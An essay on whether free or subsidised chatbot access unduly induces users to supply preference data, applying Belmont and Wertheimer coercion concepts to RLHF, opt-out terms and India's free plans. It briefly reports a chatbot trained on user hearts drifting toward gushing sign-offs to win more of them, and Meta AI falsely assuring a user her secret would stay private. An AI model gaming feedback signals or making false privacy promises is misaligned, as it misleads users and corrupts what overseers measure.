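# Undue inducement and the legitimacy of preference data from dependent AI users

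## Feedback, free access and the ethics of paying research participants

AI companies train chatbots partly on people's reactions to the answers. Some of these people are paid to judge answers, while others are ordinary users, many of them on free plans, who click thumbs up or down, pick one answer over another or just keep talking. In research ethics, undue inducement means an offer that wins someone's agreement improperly, for instance because the person finds it too good to refuse. The ethicists who developed the idea mostly had medical studies in mind. But a free product is also an offer, the company often gets data in return, and some users would struggle to replace the product if they lost it. It is still unclear whether any of this undermines the data or the claims companies base on it.

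Suppose one such user, who has no paid subscription, asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord about a broken boiler. It returns two drafts side by side with a request to choose the better one. Draft A is short and friendly, while Draft B is firmer and mentions her lease. She picks A, sends it and forgets about it. The company now holds a record of the prompt, the two drafts and her choice, and such records are called preference data.

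### From a choice to a trained model

Developers usually use such records for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually also a language model, modified to output a single number instead of text, and developers treat that number as a measure of an answer's quality.

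The tenant never gave anyone a number, though. She only showed which draft she liked better. Developers bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a score *r*, and that the chance of people preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

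If the reward model scores draft A at 1.5 and draft B at 0.5, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, which is about 0.31 if the tenant picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. Training then adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty, with larger adjustments when the choice was less expected. If a hundred users had compared the same two drafts and seventy had picked A, the best-fitting difference in scores would be ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

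Only the difference between the scores matters, so 11.5 and 10.5 would yield the same 73%. A winning answer just has to beat the other one in its pair, and Lambert points out that a pair can be useful for training even if both answers are wrong. The thirty users who wanted the firmer letter only narrow A's lead and aren't represented as a group, though perhaps they were the tenants with the most to lose. The formula has no term for who chose, why, or what other tools they could have used.

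In the last step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Through this process, the tenant's click has a very small effect on how the chatbot talks to strangers.

Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models, so it would be wrong to assume that most of the data comes from people like her. Lambert also reports that a company that shows users two answers may use their choices only to compare its models. Outsiders generally cannot tell how much of a given model's behaviour is due to users, let alone to free users.

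### Ratings, choices and conversations

Side-by-side choice is the easiest kind of user feedback to interpret, because both answers respond to the same prompt and the user knows she is judging them. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a free public website that collects only this kind of feedback. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The designers asked for comparisons because they couldn't expect a crowd of strangers to apply the same grading scale.

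An explicit rating, such as a thumb up or down, a score out of five or a heart, applies to a single answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on the hearts users could attach to its chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained the model to predict how likely a message was to get a heart. They then used that prediction as a training target for the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that weighted hearts most heavily collected 28% more of them than the baseline.

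The model also became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety dropped. If training gave hearts too much weight, a model could learn to sign off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often gave hearts to close a conversation warmly, so saying goodbye could bring a model more of them. The hearts also clustered in some kinds of conversation, including personal writing and what the team calls "AI bonding".

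The reason for picking hearts also matters. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, and they took this as a sign of lasting satisfaction. That may well be right for most users, but a person with nowhere else to go also comes back, so her return is weaker evidence that she is satisfied.

A company can also get feedback from the conversations themselves, without users deliberately rating answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of chat logs for user messages that implied a verdict on the previous answer, such as a request for clarification. Training on the content of those messages improved a model's performance on short test questions written by people, but not on longer and more complex ones. Other developers look at what users do with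 an answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) takes copying as its example and assumes that users copy an answer only when they both like it and bother to act. A user who doesn't copy an answer may therefore have disliked it, or may just have had no use for the text elsewhere.

Developers know these signals are rough. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of a chatbot in public use, reports that users tended to press the thumb button when the final answer arrived but not when the chatbot asked a clarifying question. A reward model trained on thumbs therefore scored long answers above useful questions. The developers did not train the chatbot directly on such signals but used them as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

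The differences affect consent as well as accuracy. Someone who votes between two answers knows that she is giving an opinion, even if she has no idea what becomes of it, whereas someone who copies a paragraph into an email doesn't intend to give one.

### Coercion, undue influence and three reasons to pay

Most discussions of improper offers in US research ethics start from the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979. The Tuskegee study was one of the abuses that led to the report. Its researchers followed the course of syphilis in disadvantaged Black men and deprived them of effective treatment long after it had become generally available. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and held that consent is voluntary only if it is free of coercion and undue influence.

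The commission defined coercion as "an overt threat of harm" that one person intentionally presents to another to get compliance. Undue influence works through an offer of an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward or other overture". The commission added that an inducement that would ordinarily be acceptable may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable. By that reasoning, the same free chatbot plan could be harmless to a lawyer with three other subscriptions and a problem for someone who has only that plan.

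The commission conceded that nobody can say precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. One of its examples of undue influence is odd because it is a threat, to withdraw health services, and it counts only if the person would otherwise have a right to those services. It's far from obvious that anyone has a right to a free chatbot. Ethicists have since proposed several rival theories of what makes an inducement undue.

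*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for paying research participants. Reimbursement covers the costs of taking part, such as a train fare. Compensation makes up for time and inconvenience. An incentive goes beyond both, and its only purpose is to get people to join. A payment of fifty euros could be any of these, depending on the justification for it. In practice the categories overlap, because compensation can attract people too.

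People who oversee research treat these reasons for payment differently. *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement* (Largent, Grady and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2010 survey of 610 members and staff of US ethics committees and others in the field. For healthy volunteers, 98% of respondents accepted reimbursement (Al and colleagues give the figure as 97%) and 94% accepted compensation for time and inconvenience. Only 58% accepted money as an incentive, and 37% as compensation for risk.

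The same respondents were less consistent in applying these concepts than those figures suggest. 82% agreed that a payment coerces people if it leaves them feeling they have no reasonable alternative to taking part. The survey then described Mary, who had lost her job, needed money and felt she had no reasonable alternative to joining a malaria vaccine study. Just 24% said that Mary had been coerced, while 64% said she had been unduly influenced. Largent and colleagues suspect that many respondents hold research to a standard they would never apply to a job, where the purpose of offering money is to get people to do things. *A taxing problem*, a 2024 article on research payments, notes that a US government advisory committee has since come to regard most kinds of payment as raising no concern about undue influence.

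The survey is good evidence of what a profession believed in 2010, but not of who was right. Its response rate was 44%, and it did not ask about software, so applying it to AI feedback is an inference, as is applying the Belmont definitions. The answers about benefits other than cash do seem to carry over. Of the respondents, 67% worried that free medical care might sway participants, compared with 20% for T-shirts and mugs. A free chatbot is probably closer to a mug for most users, though it may be closer to medical care for a few.

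Free, discounted or subsidised access doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories. It doesn't reimburse an expense, and it isn't obviously compensation, since a chatbot company will typically give the same free plan to a user who never rates anything. Incentive is the closest match. *Chatbot Arena* uses the word in nearly this sense, reporting its designers' belief that letting people type whatever they liked created incentives to take part, "particularly given that we offer a free service". Visitors had to accept terms that allowed public release of their data before they could use the service. An ordinary free plan also has other purposes, such as winning future subscribers, and a company could fairly object that it would offer the plan with or without the feedback.

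### Kinds of dependence

Much of the worry concerns dependent users, meaning people for whom losing the product would be serious because the alternatives are unaffordable, worse or absent. The Belmont commission wrote of the "dependent status" of groups such as the very sick and the economically disadvantaged, and warned researchers against recruiting them merely because they were easy to reach or manipulate. It did not distinguish kinds of dependence, but for chatbots a rough division into four is useful, though the exact borders are unimportant.

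Financial dependence is the simplest kind. The tenant might want a product that keeps no record of her conversations but be unable to pay for one. A freelance translator who has spent a year building her working routine around one chatbot depends on it practically. She could afford to switch, but her saved instructions and files won't transfer. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night because there is no one else to talk to depends on it emotionally, and a cheaper or more capable rival would not replace it. A pupil whose school has adopted a single product depends on it institutionally, because someone else made the choice and may penalise her for opting out.

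Different terms from the Belmont Report fit these situations. The remark about vulnerability fits the tenant's case best. The pupil's case is closer to what the commission said about people in positions of authority, whose urging most readily becomes unjustifiable pressure when they can impose sanctions. Emotional dependence fits worst, since it may involve neither a threat nor an unusually generous offer, but it could directly affect the data. If hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with an AI, as Han and colleagues observed, a reward model trained on hearts learns disproportionately from those conversations. One person can be dependent in several of these ways at once.

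### What the US rules cover

A university scientist who wanted to study any of these people would normally have to go through an ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, but a company that trains on their feedback usually doesn't. The main federal regulation, the Common Rule, applies to research that a participating federal department or agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", as quoted by Marshall University. UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* summarises the rule's definition of a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator gathers information by interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. The Food and Drug Administration has separate rules for experiments with "test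 articles" such as drugs and medical devices, a category that doesn't ordinarily include general-purpose chatbots.

Companies that improve their own products with their own money therefore tend to fall outside the regulation, because no federal agency is paying and because the aim is a better product rather than generalizable knowledge. The first reason is much stronger. Han and colleagues assigned users at random to three versions of a model, measured the difference and published the method as a framework for others to use, which looks a lot like research as the regulation defines it. Meta could answer that it designed the test to choose between models and that the paper was a by-product. Without federal money, that question seldom needs to be settled. A university team with a federal grant could be subject to the rules while working with very similar data.

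The Belmont commission instead distinguished research from "practice", meaning interventions designed solely to benefit a particular patient or client, and wanted review for any activity with an element of research. Training on the tenant's choice is hardly practice in that sense, because most of the benefit goes to the company and to later users. But the commission was thinking about medicine and behavioural science, and it expressly declined to set policy for social experiments. Its principles can still serve as a standard for judging AI feedback, but they don't show that anyone has broken a rule.

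### Three questions about the data

Suppose a company says its chatbot reflects what its users want, and cites millions of choices like the tenant's as evidence. That claim could have three problems, each of which needs a separate answer.

Coercion, undue inducement and exploitation all bear on whether the data was rightly obtained, as does what the user knew when she accepted the terms. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it can happen even when that person agrees and benefits.

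Valid consent doesn't guarantee that preference data measures what people value. A user may choose the friendly draft because she thinks friendliness works, because she is afraid of her landlord, or because it is shorter. A defect in her consent wouldn't automatically make her choice misleading either.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between people who extend the designers' judgement, people who supply evidence and people who have authority over the outcome. The tenant's click might give the company accurate evidence about tenants. But if the company wants to say that its users decided how the chatbot should behave, it also has to explain why her choice should bind anyone else, including the thirty who picked the other draft.

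## How AI companies give access and collect data

An offer can only induce people to share data if sharing gets them something they wouldn't otherwise have. Medical researchers rarely need to check this, because a volunteer who turns down a study doesn't get the money. With chatbots, whether sharing gets people anything depends on the provider. Some websites let people use a model for free only if they agree to share their conversations. OpenAI sells software developers access without requiring them to share data, but gives some of them free usage if they do. The companies behind the big consumer chatbots mostly train on people's conversations unless they object, and people who object can usually keep using the chatbot, so sharing usually gets them nothing extra.

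| Arrangement | What the user gets | What the provider gets | Sharing at the start | If the user refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's complimentary tokens | Free daily use of models in their own software | Prompts and answers | Off | Pays the normal price |
| LMArena | Free use of many models | Votes and conversations, which it may publish | Required | Can't use the site |
| WildChat | Free use of ChatGPT | Conversations for a public dataset | Required | Can't use the project's page |
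| ChatGPT, personal plans | The chatbot | Conversations | On | Keeps the chatbot and its chat history |
| Gemini | The chatbot | Conversations | On | Keeps the chatbot but loses saved chats |
| Claude, personal plans | The chatbot | Conversations | On | Keeps the chatbot, and Anthropic stores chats for less time |
| Meta AI | The chatbot | Conversations | On | Can't opt out of training |

### Free tokens for shared prompts

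OpenAI offers developers the clearest exchange of access for data, one that most chatbot users will never see. Developers build their own software on OpenAI's models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. They pay by the token, a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI doesn't train on this traffic by default, but in December 2024 it began giving free tokens to organisations that agreed to share their prompts and the models' answers. The programme was due to end in February 2025, but OpenAI extended it to April (OpenAI, 2025), and it was still running in 2026.

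Under the current terms, set out in OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, an organisation that qualifies and opts in gets up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and up to 10 million a day on smaller ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna. The limits are 250,000 and 2.5 million for organisations in the lowest two of OpenAI's API usage tiers. OpenAI doesn't explain there how it decides who qualifies, and owners have to check their settings page for the offer. One developer complained on the company's forum that all their friends had it.

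The allowance resets at midnight UTC, and OpenAI charges full price for any request that would cross the limit. In OpenAI's example, an organisation that has used 975,000 tokens sends a request of 30,000 and pays for all 30,000. The account also needs a positive balance, so an organisation with no money can't use the free tokens. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before it ends the programme.

The value of this depends on the models, because their prices differ widely. Suppose, using made-up prices, that a larger model costs $3 per million tokens and a smaller one $0.50, averaged over prompts and answers. An organisation that used up both allowances every day for thirty days would save 30 × (1 × $3 + 10 × $0.50), or $240 a month. In the lowest two tiers it would save $60. Few organisations will hit both limits every day, so the typical saving is probably smaller. It could still matter to a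 student with a side project, but would hardly matter to a bank.

An organisation that refuses keeps the API and pays the ordinary rate, so the offer leaves it no worse off. The offer is also an incentive as Al and colleagues define the word, and OpenAI's usage dashboard labels the free tokens "data sharing incentive tier". OpenAI makes smaller offers of the same kind. Organisations that share their evaluations, which are tests of how well a model does a task, can run up to seven a week for free, and those that share data from one type of custom training get a discount on using the resulting model.

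Only an organisation's owner can switch sharing on, and in doing so the owner confirms having "the appropriate permissions" for OpenAI to use the data. But the owner may not have written any of that data. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler had drafted her letter with a tool that a housing charity had built on OpenAI's API for its website. If the charity accepted the offer, it would save $60 a month, and OpenAI would receive her account of the boiler, the landlord and anything else she typed. She would get no tokens and might never have heard of the programme.

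OpenAI asks organisations not to share sensitive or confidential information, but a charity can hardly stop tenants from mentioning their rent arrears. The charity could ask tenants for permission first, or share only the projects that contain nobody else's words. If it does neither, the usual worry about inducement concerns the wrong person. The owner may have weighed the offer sensibly, but the tenant was the one who needed to agree, and she was offered nothing.

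Most of the data OpenAI gets consists of prompts and answers without ratings, which are not preference data in the narrow sense. The company says it will use them to identify usage patterns, measure the quality of its models and inform future training. It could also infer preferences from users' follow-up messages, as Liu and colleagues did. A separate setting, also off by default, collects explicit ratings by adding a thumbs-down button to the page where developers try out models.

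### Free use for votes and logs

Chatbot Arena, the voting website that later became LMArena, sets a stricter condition for access. Visitors can chat for free without voting, but they must first accept the terms on public release of their data.

WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations published in 2024, used a similar arrangement without the votes. Its researchers put ChatGPT on a public web page, covered the cost and let people use it for free if they agreed to have their chats collected and released. At the time, OpenAI largely reserved GPT-4 for paying subscribers, so visitors who couldn't afford a subscription had more reason than most to agree. WildChat is one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues searched for implied verdicts.

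These two projects come closest to a paid study, because visitors who refuse to take part get nothing from the project. They are also unusually open about this exchange, so visitors who accept have at least seen the terms. The big consumer products are nearly the reverse, since users can often refuse and lose little, but many don't know there is anything to refuse.

### Training by default

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 privacy policies, help pages and other documents from six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, because its privacy policy doesn't discuss AI training. For that company they relied on a notice in the chatbot itself and entered "Not Specified" in their summary table. Anthropic was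 the last of the six to adopt this default. Until September 2025 it trained on consumer chats only if users opted in, and it then began training on them unless users opt out (Stanford HAI, *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, 2025).

Business customers get the opposite default. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying customers have privacy from the start while consumers have to ask for it or can't get it. But many consumers pay too. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, sharing starts switched on for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business, education and healthcare workspaces, so someone with an expensive personal subscription has the same default as someone who pays nothing. The pupil whose school chose her chatbot may be better protected than either if the school bought the education version.

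Subscribers, like free users, provide training data unless they change the setting, so free access isn't simply an exchange of data for service. Free access brings in far more people, which gives a company more conversations to train on, but a free user who opts out of training in ChatGPT can still use the chatbot for free.

How much a user loses by opting out varies. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five providers' terms and settings as of 23 February 2026. He found no penalty at OpenAI, where the chatbot works as before and old chats stay in the history. OpenAI still promises this on its help page.

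Google makes users give up more to opt out. Gemini users can stop the use of their future chats by turning off a setting called "Keep Activity", but Gemini then saves their chats for no more than 72 hours. Outside the UK and the European Economic Area, they also lose features that rely on saved chats, such as personalisation. This may help to explain an inconsistency in King and colleagues' paper, which lists Google as offering an opt-out in its table but criticises it in the text for having no clear route to one.

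How much users give up depends on how they use the product. A person who asks Gemini for a recipe once a week would barely notice a missing history. The freelance translator from the earlier example returns to the same long threads every working day, so for her the setting removes the part of the product she relies on. Christakis thinks a loss like that makes consent materially less voluntary. Whether he is right depends on what she was already entitled to and what other products she could use.

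Claude users who opt out of training lose no features. Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years if a user allows training and for 30 days if not, though the longer period doesn't apply to conversations the user deletes. xAI's chatbot Grok also keeps working after an opt-out. But in January 2026 the social network X, where many people use Grok, widened its terms to claim a licence over prompts and answers "for any purpose", and Christakis suspects that this weakens the opt-out. The Chinese company DeepSeek tells users that they may opt out but doesn't clearly describe how.

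Even a free and well-labelled opt-out applies only to new conversations. It can't remove the influence of old ones from a model already trained on them. Providers also keep exceptions for safety. If Anthropic's safety filters flag a conversation, the company may still use it to improve its safety systems. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that helps approved users with sensitive cybersecurity work, even if those users have opted out in their general settings.

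### A thumbs-up after opting out

For preference data, the most important exception is feedback. Suppose the tenant has turned off training in ChatGPT, and later clicks thumbs down on a bad answer about boilers. OpenAI's current terms let it train on the whole chat, including her explanation at the start of why she was behind on the rent, if she gave one. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that "the entire conversation associated with that feedback may be used" for training.

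Christakis found the same rule at xAI. He argues that a careful user who opts out and then rates an answer is unknowingly consenting again, one conversation at a time. OpenAI could reply that rating is voluntary and that people who rate an answer want the company to learn from their opinion. That is a fair reason to collect the rating and the answer it refers to, but a much less convincing one for collecting the earlier messages in the conversation. A feedback form pictured in OpenAI's help pages includes a training notice, so some users are warned when they give feedback. xAI puts the caveat on a help page, not beside the opt-out.

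It also isn't clear what counts as feedback. OpenAI gives a thumbs up or down as an example ("such as"), so other signals may count too. The tenant's choice between draft A and draft B looks like feedback in the ordinary sense, and a user who has opted out can't tell from those terms whether making that choice would share the whole chat.

Users who have already opted out of training are the most likely to be caught by this. A company that trains on such a user's conversation has her click, which records what she liked, and her earlier refusal to let it train on her chats. It would be odd to treat the click as better evidence of what she agreed to, since she probably opted out deliberately and clicked in passing.

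### Consent screens

A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks or steers people into choices that go against their interests. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, lists 37 that could apply to chatbots. Under "Bad Defaults", it includes the training setting that is on by default, which many people never find. Under "Disguised Data Collection", it criticises Meta AI, which doesn't let users opt out of training on their chats.

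Other patterns come from what the chatbot writes. When the team told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret, it answered that the secret was safe, and when pressed, it replied "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Christakis found that all five providers he studied reserve the right to have humans read conversations, and that only Gemini warned users about this in the interface. Meta wasn't one of the five, but Joshi and colleagues cite reports that contractors had read its users' chats. A user who believed Meta AI's promise of secrecy would be badly mistaken about what she had agreed to.

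They also report that a researcher lost two years of work after switching off ChatGPT's "data consent" option, because the system deleted the whole chat history. According to OpenAI's current help page, opting out neither deletes nor hides saved chats. The two accounts may describe different versions of the product or different settings. But a user who has heard about the researcher's loss has some reason not to opt out, even if doing so no longer deletes chats.

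King and colleagues call the wording of OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", guilt-shaming, because someone who declines seems to be letting other people down. This is a little harsh, since the text under the switch says plainly that OpenAI will use the content to train its models, and better models probably do benefit other users. The switch's default setting seems a bigger problem than its name, because most people keep defaults.

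It is hard to say how many users these designs mislead. Joshi and colleagues built their list from earlier research on other kinds of software and illustrated it with examples, so it shows what can happen but not how often. Surveys help a little. Christakis cites a UK study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, and a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 US adults in which fewer than 29% accepted the use of health information for training. The questions were general, and people often say they care more about privacy than their behaviour suggests. Still, not everyone who left the switch on should be counted as having agreed.

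### India's free year

The largest recent test of subsidised access took place in India. In November 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, free for a year to everyone in the country. Go had cost about $54 a year there and launched with ten times the message limit of the free plan. Google gave customers of Reliance Jio, India's biggest telecom company, 18 months of a Gemini subscription worth $400. Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, gave customers of the rival network Airtel a year of a plan that normally costs $200. OpenAI's offer was worth the least, but people didn't need a particular phone company to get it.

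*With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times, cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in India by December. That was more than twice as many as in the United States. Gemini had 17 million, against 3 million in the US. Reuters linked the surge to the free plans and noted that ChatGPT's daily users had risen 607% in a year. But ChatGPT Go had been free for little more than a month of that year, so most of the growth may have had other causes. Gemini's daily users rose 15% after the Jio offer began, a much smaller increase but a better measure of a giveaway's effect.

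Five AI analysts told Reuters that the offers would help the companies collect training data, particularly conversations that mix languages and dialects in ways existing datasets lack. In the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*, Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint Research also mentioned data, but he first described a plan to get Indians "hooked" on the tools and charge them later. He said that even if only 5% of free users subscribed, that would be a significant number. Pragya Misra, an OpenAI executive in India, described the free year as part of a "continued India-first commitment" and a way to make the tools more accessible.

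These motives don't exclude one another, and the analysts had no inside knowledge of how the companies weighed them. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity didn't answer either outlet's questions. OpenAI didn't make the free year conditional on sharing data, which seems to count against data as the main reason. But it had little need to, because training was on by default for Go, and if most people leave defaults alone, a company can collect most of the data without requiring users to share it.

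Anees Hassan, a PhD student in Hyderabad, told Reuters that he used the free ChatGPT and Gemini offers for three hours a day to find citations, polish his writing and make images for presentations. He had kept reaching the limits of the ordinary free plan. He opted out of training because he worried about "data harvesting", and he went on using both products. His case shows that a heavy user could opt out and keep the free access. It doesn't show that many did, and a doctoral student who reads about data harvesting is probably better at finding the setting than most people who took the offer.

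Indian law did little to close that gap. The country had passed a data protection act in 2023, but the government hadn't put it into effect when the giveaways began. The BBC reported that similar offers in the European Union would have had to meet consent and data protection requirements, making them harder to launch on that scale.

In August 2026, before the free year was over, OpenAI announced that it would show ads below ChatGPT's answers to adults in India on the Free and Go plans. According to IANS's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* (2026), the company said advertisers would see only aggregate figures such as views and clicks, and never anyone's chats. OpenAI itself may still use chats to choose ads. In the US version that Christakis examined in February, it personalised ads by default and could draw on past conversations if the user had also left memory on.

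People who claimed Go in November 2025 did so two months before OpenAI first announced that it would test advertising. They could still leave, and the year was still free. For many users, a labelled advert under an answer will have been a minor irritation. Whether changing a deal wrongs people who have come to rely on it is a question about coercion and baselines.

OpenAI reported more than 100 million weekly users in India in February 2026. In November, its head in the country, Prabhjeet Singh, said that India now had more weekly users than any other country and that the number had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). He gave no total, but if January's figure was close to February's, November's would be around 200 million. Singh also described how hard it is to turn this use into paid subscriptions.

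The first free years of ChatGPT Go began to run out on 4 November 2026. Unless users cancelled, their plans would renew at ₹399 a month, or ₹4,788 a year. Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) explained how users could find their own end date and stop the charge, and its *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) repeated the warning on 1 December. Like the training setting, the renewal gives the company what it wants when users do nothing, but a charge is easier to notice because it appears on a bank statement.

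*ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes reports that some users who filled in a cancellation survey got another offer, a discount to ₹99 a month for three months (₹297 in all). OpenAI hasn't explained who qualifies or whether the discount is a test. The article passes on advice that users who want the discount should give price as their reason for leaving and, if asked, name Gemini as the replacement.

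Anyone who follows that advice is giving OpenAI feedback in return for cheaper access, and the feedback may be false. A user who was leaving because of the adverts, or because she had stopped trusting the company with her chats, has a reason to click "price" instead if she believes it will get her the discount. The discount doesn't formally depend on honest answers or, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, on particular ones. Users who don't get it and can't afford ₹399 a month can go back to the ordinary free plan, which has tighter limits, adverts and a training setting that is on by default.

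## Coercion and the cost of refusing

Suppose a chatbot company tells its free users to share their chats for training or lose free access. Most big providers let people opt out and keep using the service, though Meta AI comes close to this ultimatum by offering no opt-out. The tenant with the broken boiler has only just signed up and may try another chatbot. The freelance translator has worked with this one every day for a year, and the pupil's school requires her to use it for homework. The same message puts very different pressure on each of them, and philosophers disagree about when such pressure amounts to coercion.

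### Wertheimer's two-part test

The standard test for coercion in research ethics comes from the philosopher Alan Wertheimer. *Payment for research participation* (Wertheimer and Miller, 2008) applies it to consent. A's coercion invalidates B's consent only if A proposes to violate B's rights or fail to meet an obligation to B unless B complies, and B has no reasonable alternative to complying.

A robber who demands "your money or your life" coerces her victim because she threatens to violate his right not to be killed and leaves him no reasonable alternative. In *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), Millum and Garnett contrast her with a surgeon who tells a patient with appendicitis that he will probably die without an operation. The patient's alternative is just as bad, but the surgeon doesn't coerce him, even if she charges for the operation, because she isn't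 proposing to take away anything he has a right to.

The usual conclusion is that paying research participants is not coercive. Millum and Garnett imagine a company that tests a blood pressure drug in a very poor area and offers about $100 to people who live on less than a dollar a day. These people would find it very hard to refuse, but the researchers have no duty to give them $100, and anyone who refuses is no worse off than if the researchers had never come. Wertheimer and Miller conclude that an offer of a benefit cannot be coercion.

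Many people outside philosophy disagree. Grimwade, Savulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Payment in challenge studies*, surveyed the UK public about research that deliberately infects healthy volunteers. Of 264 respondents, 57% agreed that large payments could force people to take part. They may be reacting to something that Wertheimer's test leaves out, though a survey can't settle what coercion is.

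The test is also harder to apply to chatbots than to cash. The translator already has her chatbot, whereas a volunteer doesn't have the $100 before the researchers arrive. Telling the translator to share her chats or lose the chatbot could therefore be either an offer to continue a favour or a threat to take something away.

### Worse off than what?

A threat proposes to make someone worse off and an offer proposes to make her better off, so telling the two apart requires a baseline. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by Kiener, retells an example that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, since nobody should be beating the man or owning him.

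Wertheimer's test for consent uses rights as the baseline, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he held that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on his work, gives the example of someone who will rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. The proposal is an offer if the swimmer would otherwise drown, but a threat if the rescuer has a duty to save him anyway.

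At least three baselines are plausible for chatbots: what the user could expect, what somebody owes her, and what she had before. The table shows whether refusing to share would leave each user worse off.

| User who refuses | Compared with what she could expect | Compared with what others owe her | Compared with what she had before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant, new to the product | No worse off, if the condition always applied | No worse off | No worse off |
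| Translator, after a year | Depends on what the company led her to expect | Worse off, if the company promised access without sharing | Worse off |
| Pupil, whose school requires it | Worse off | Worse off, if the school owes her an education without this condition | Worse off, if she could do her homework without it before |

The tenant is the easy case because she had no chatbot this morning and still won't have one if she refuses. Steel and Wendler (2022), in *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation*, compare this kind of proposal to telling an acquaintance that you will cook him dinner if he brings a bottle of wine. He has no right to the dinner, so the condition doesn't coerce him. The tenant has no right to a free chatbot either, so the condition doesn't seem to coerce her. On Wertheimer's test, this would be true even if she couldn't afford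 any other chatbot, because having no reasonable alternative isn't enough by itself to make a proposal coercive.

Losing access would leave the translator worse off than she was yesterday, when she had it without sharing, but it is less clear that she could expect to keep it, so the baselines may give different results. People in India who claimed a free year of ChatGPT Go took a plan with an end date, so OpenAI doesn't threaten them by ending it on time. Companies can also reserve the right to change their terms. But *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), which compares the terms of five AI providers, notes that users tend not to read such terms and that updates come at random intervals. A clause reserving that right is therefore weak evidence of what users expected.

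A company can create an obligation by making a promise. If it told users that it would never train on their chats, or that the plan would stay free for a year, the translator has a claim against it even if nobody has a general right to a free chatbot.

You can also threaten someone by saying you will withdraw something you never owed them. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 starts demanding a disagreeable task as well. The supplier has no duty to sell drugs, and morally he shouldn't. Nozick still thought he was making a threat, because the addict prefers the usual arrangement and the supplier proposes to end it. Zimmerman also borrows Daniel Lyons's example of a donor who has funded a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The money was always a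 gift, and the demand may well be just, but Zimmerman considers the threat coercive.

A chatbot company seems more like the donor than the drug supplier, but making a deal worse is not always a threat. Zimmerman accepts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that if the baseline is whatever a seller normally does, a shopkeeper who raises his prices would be threatening his customers. Customers who can get a better price elsewhere have merely received an unattractive proposal.

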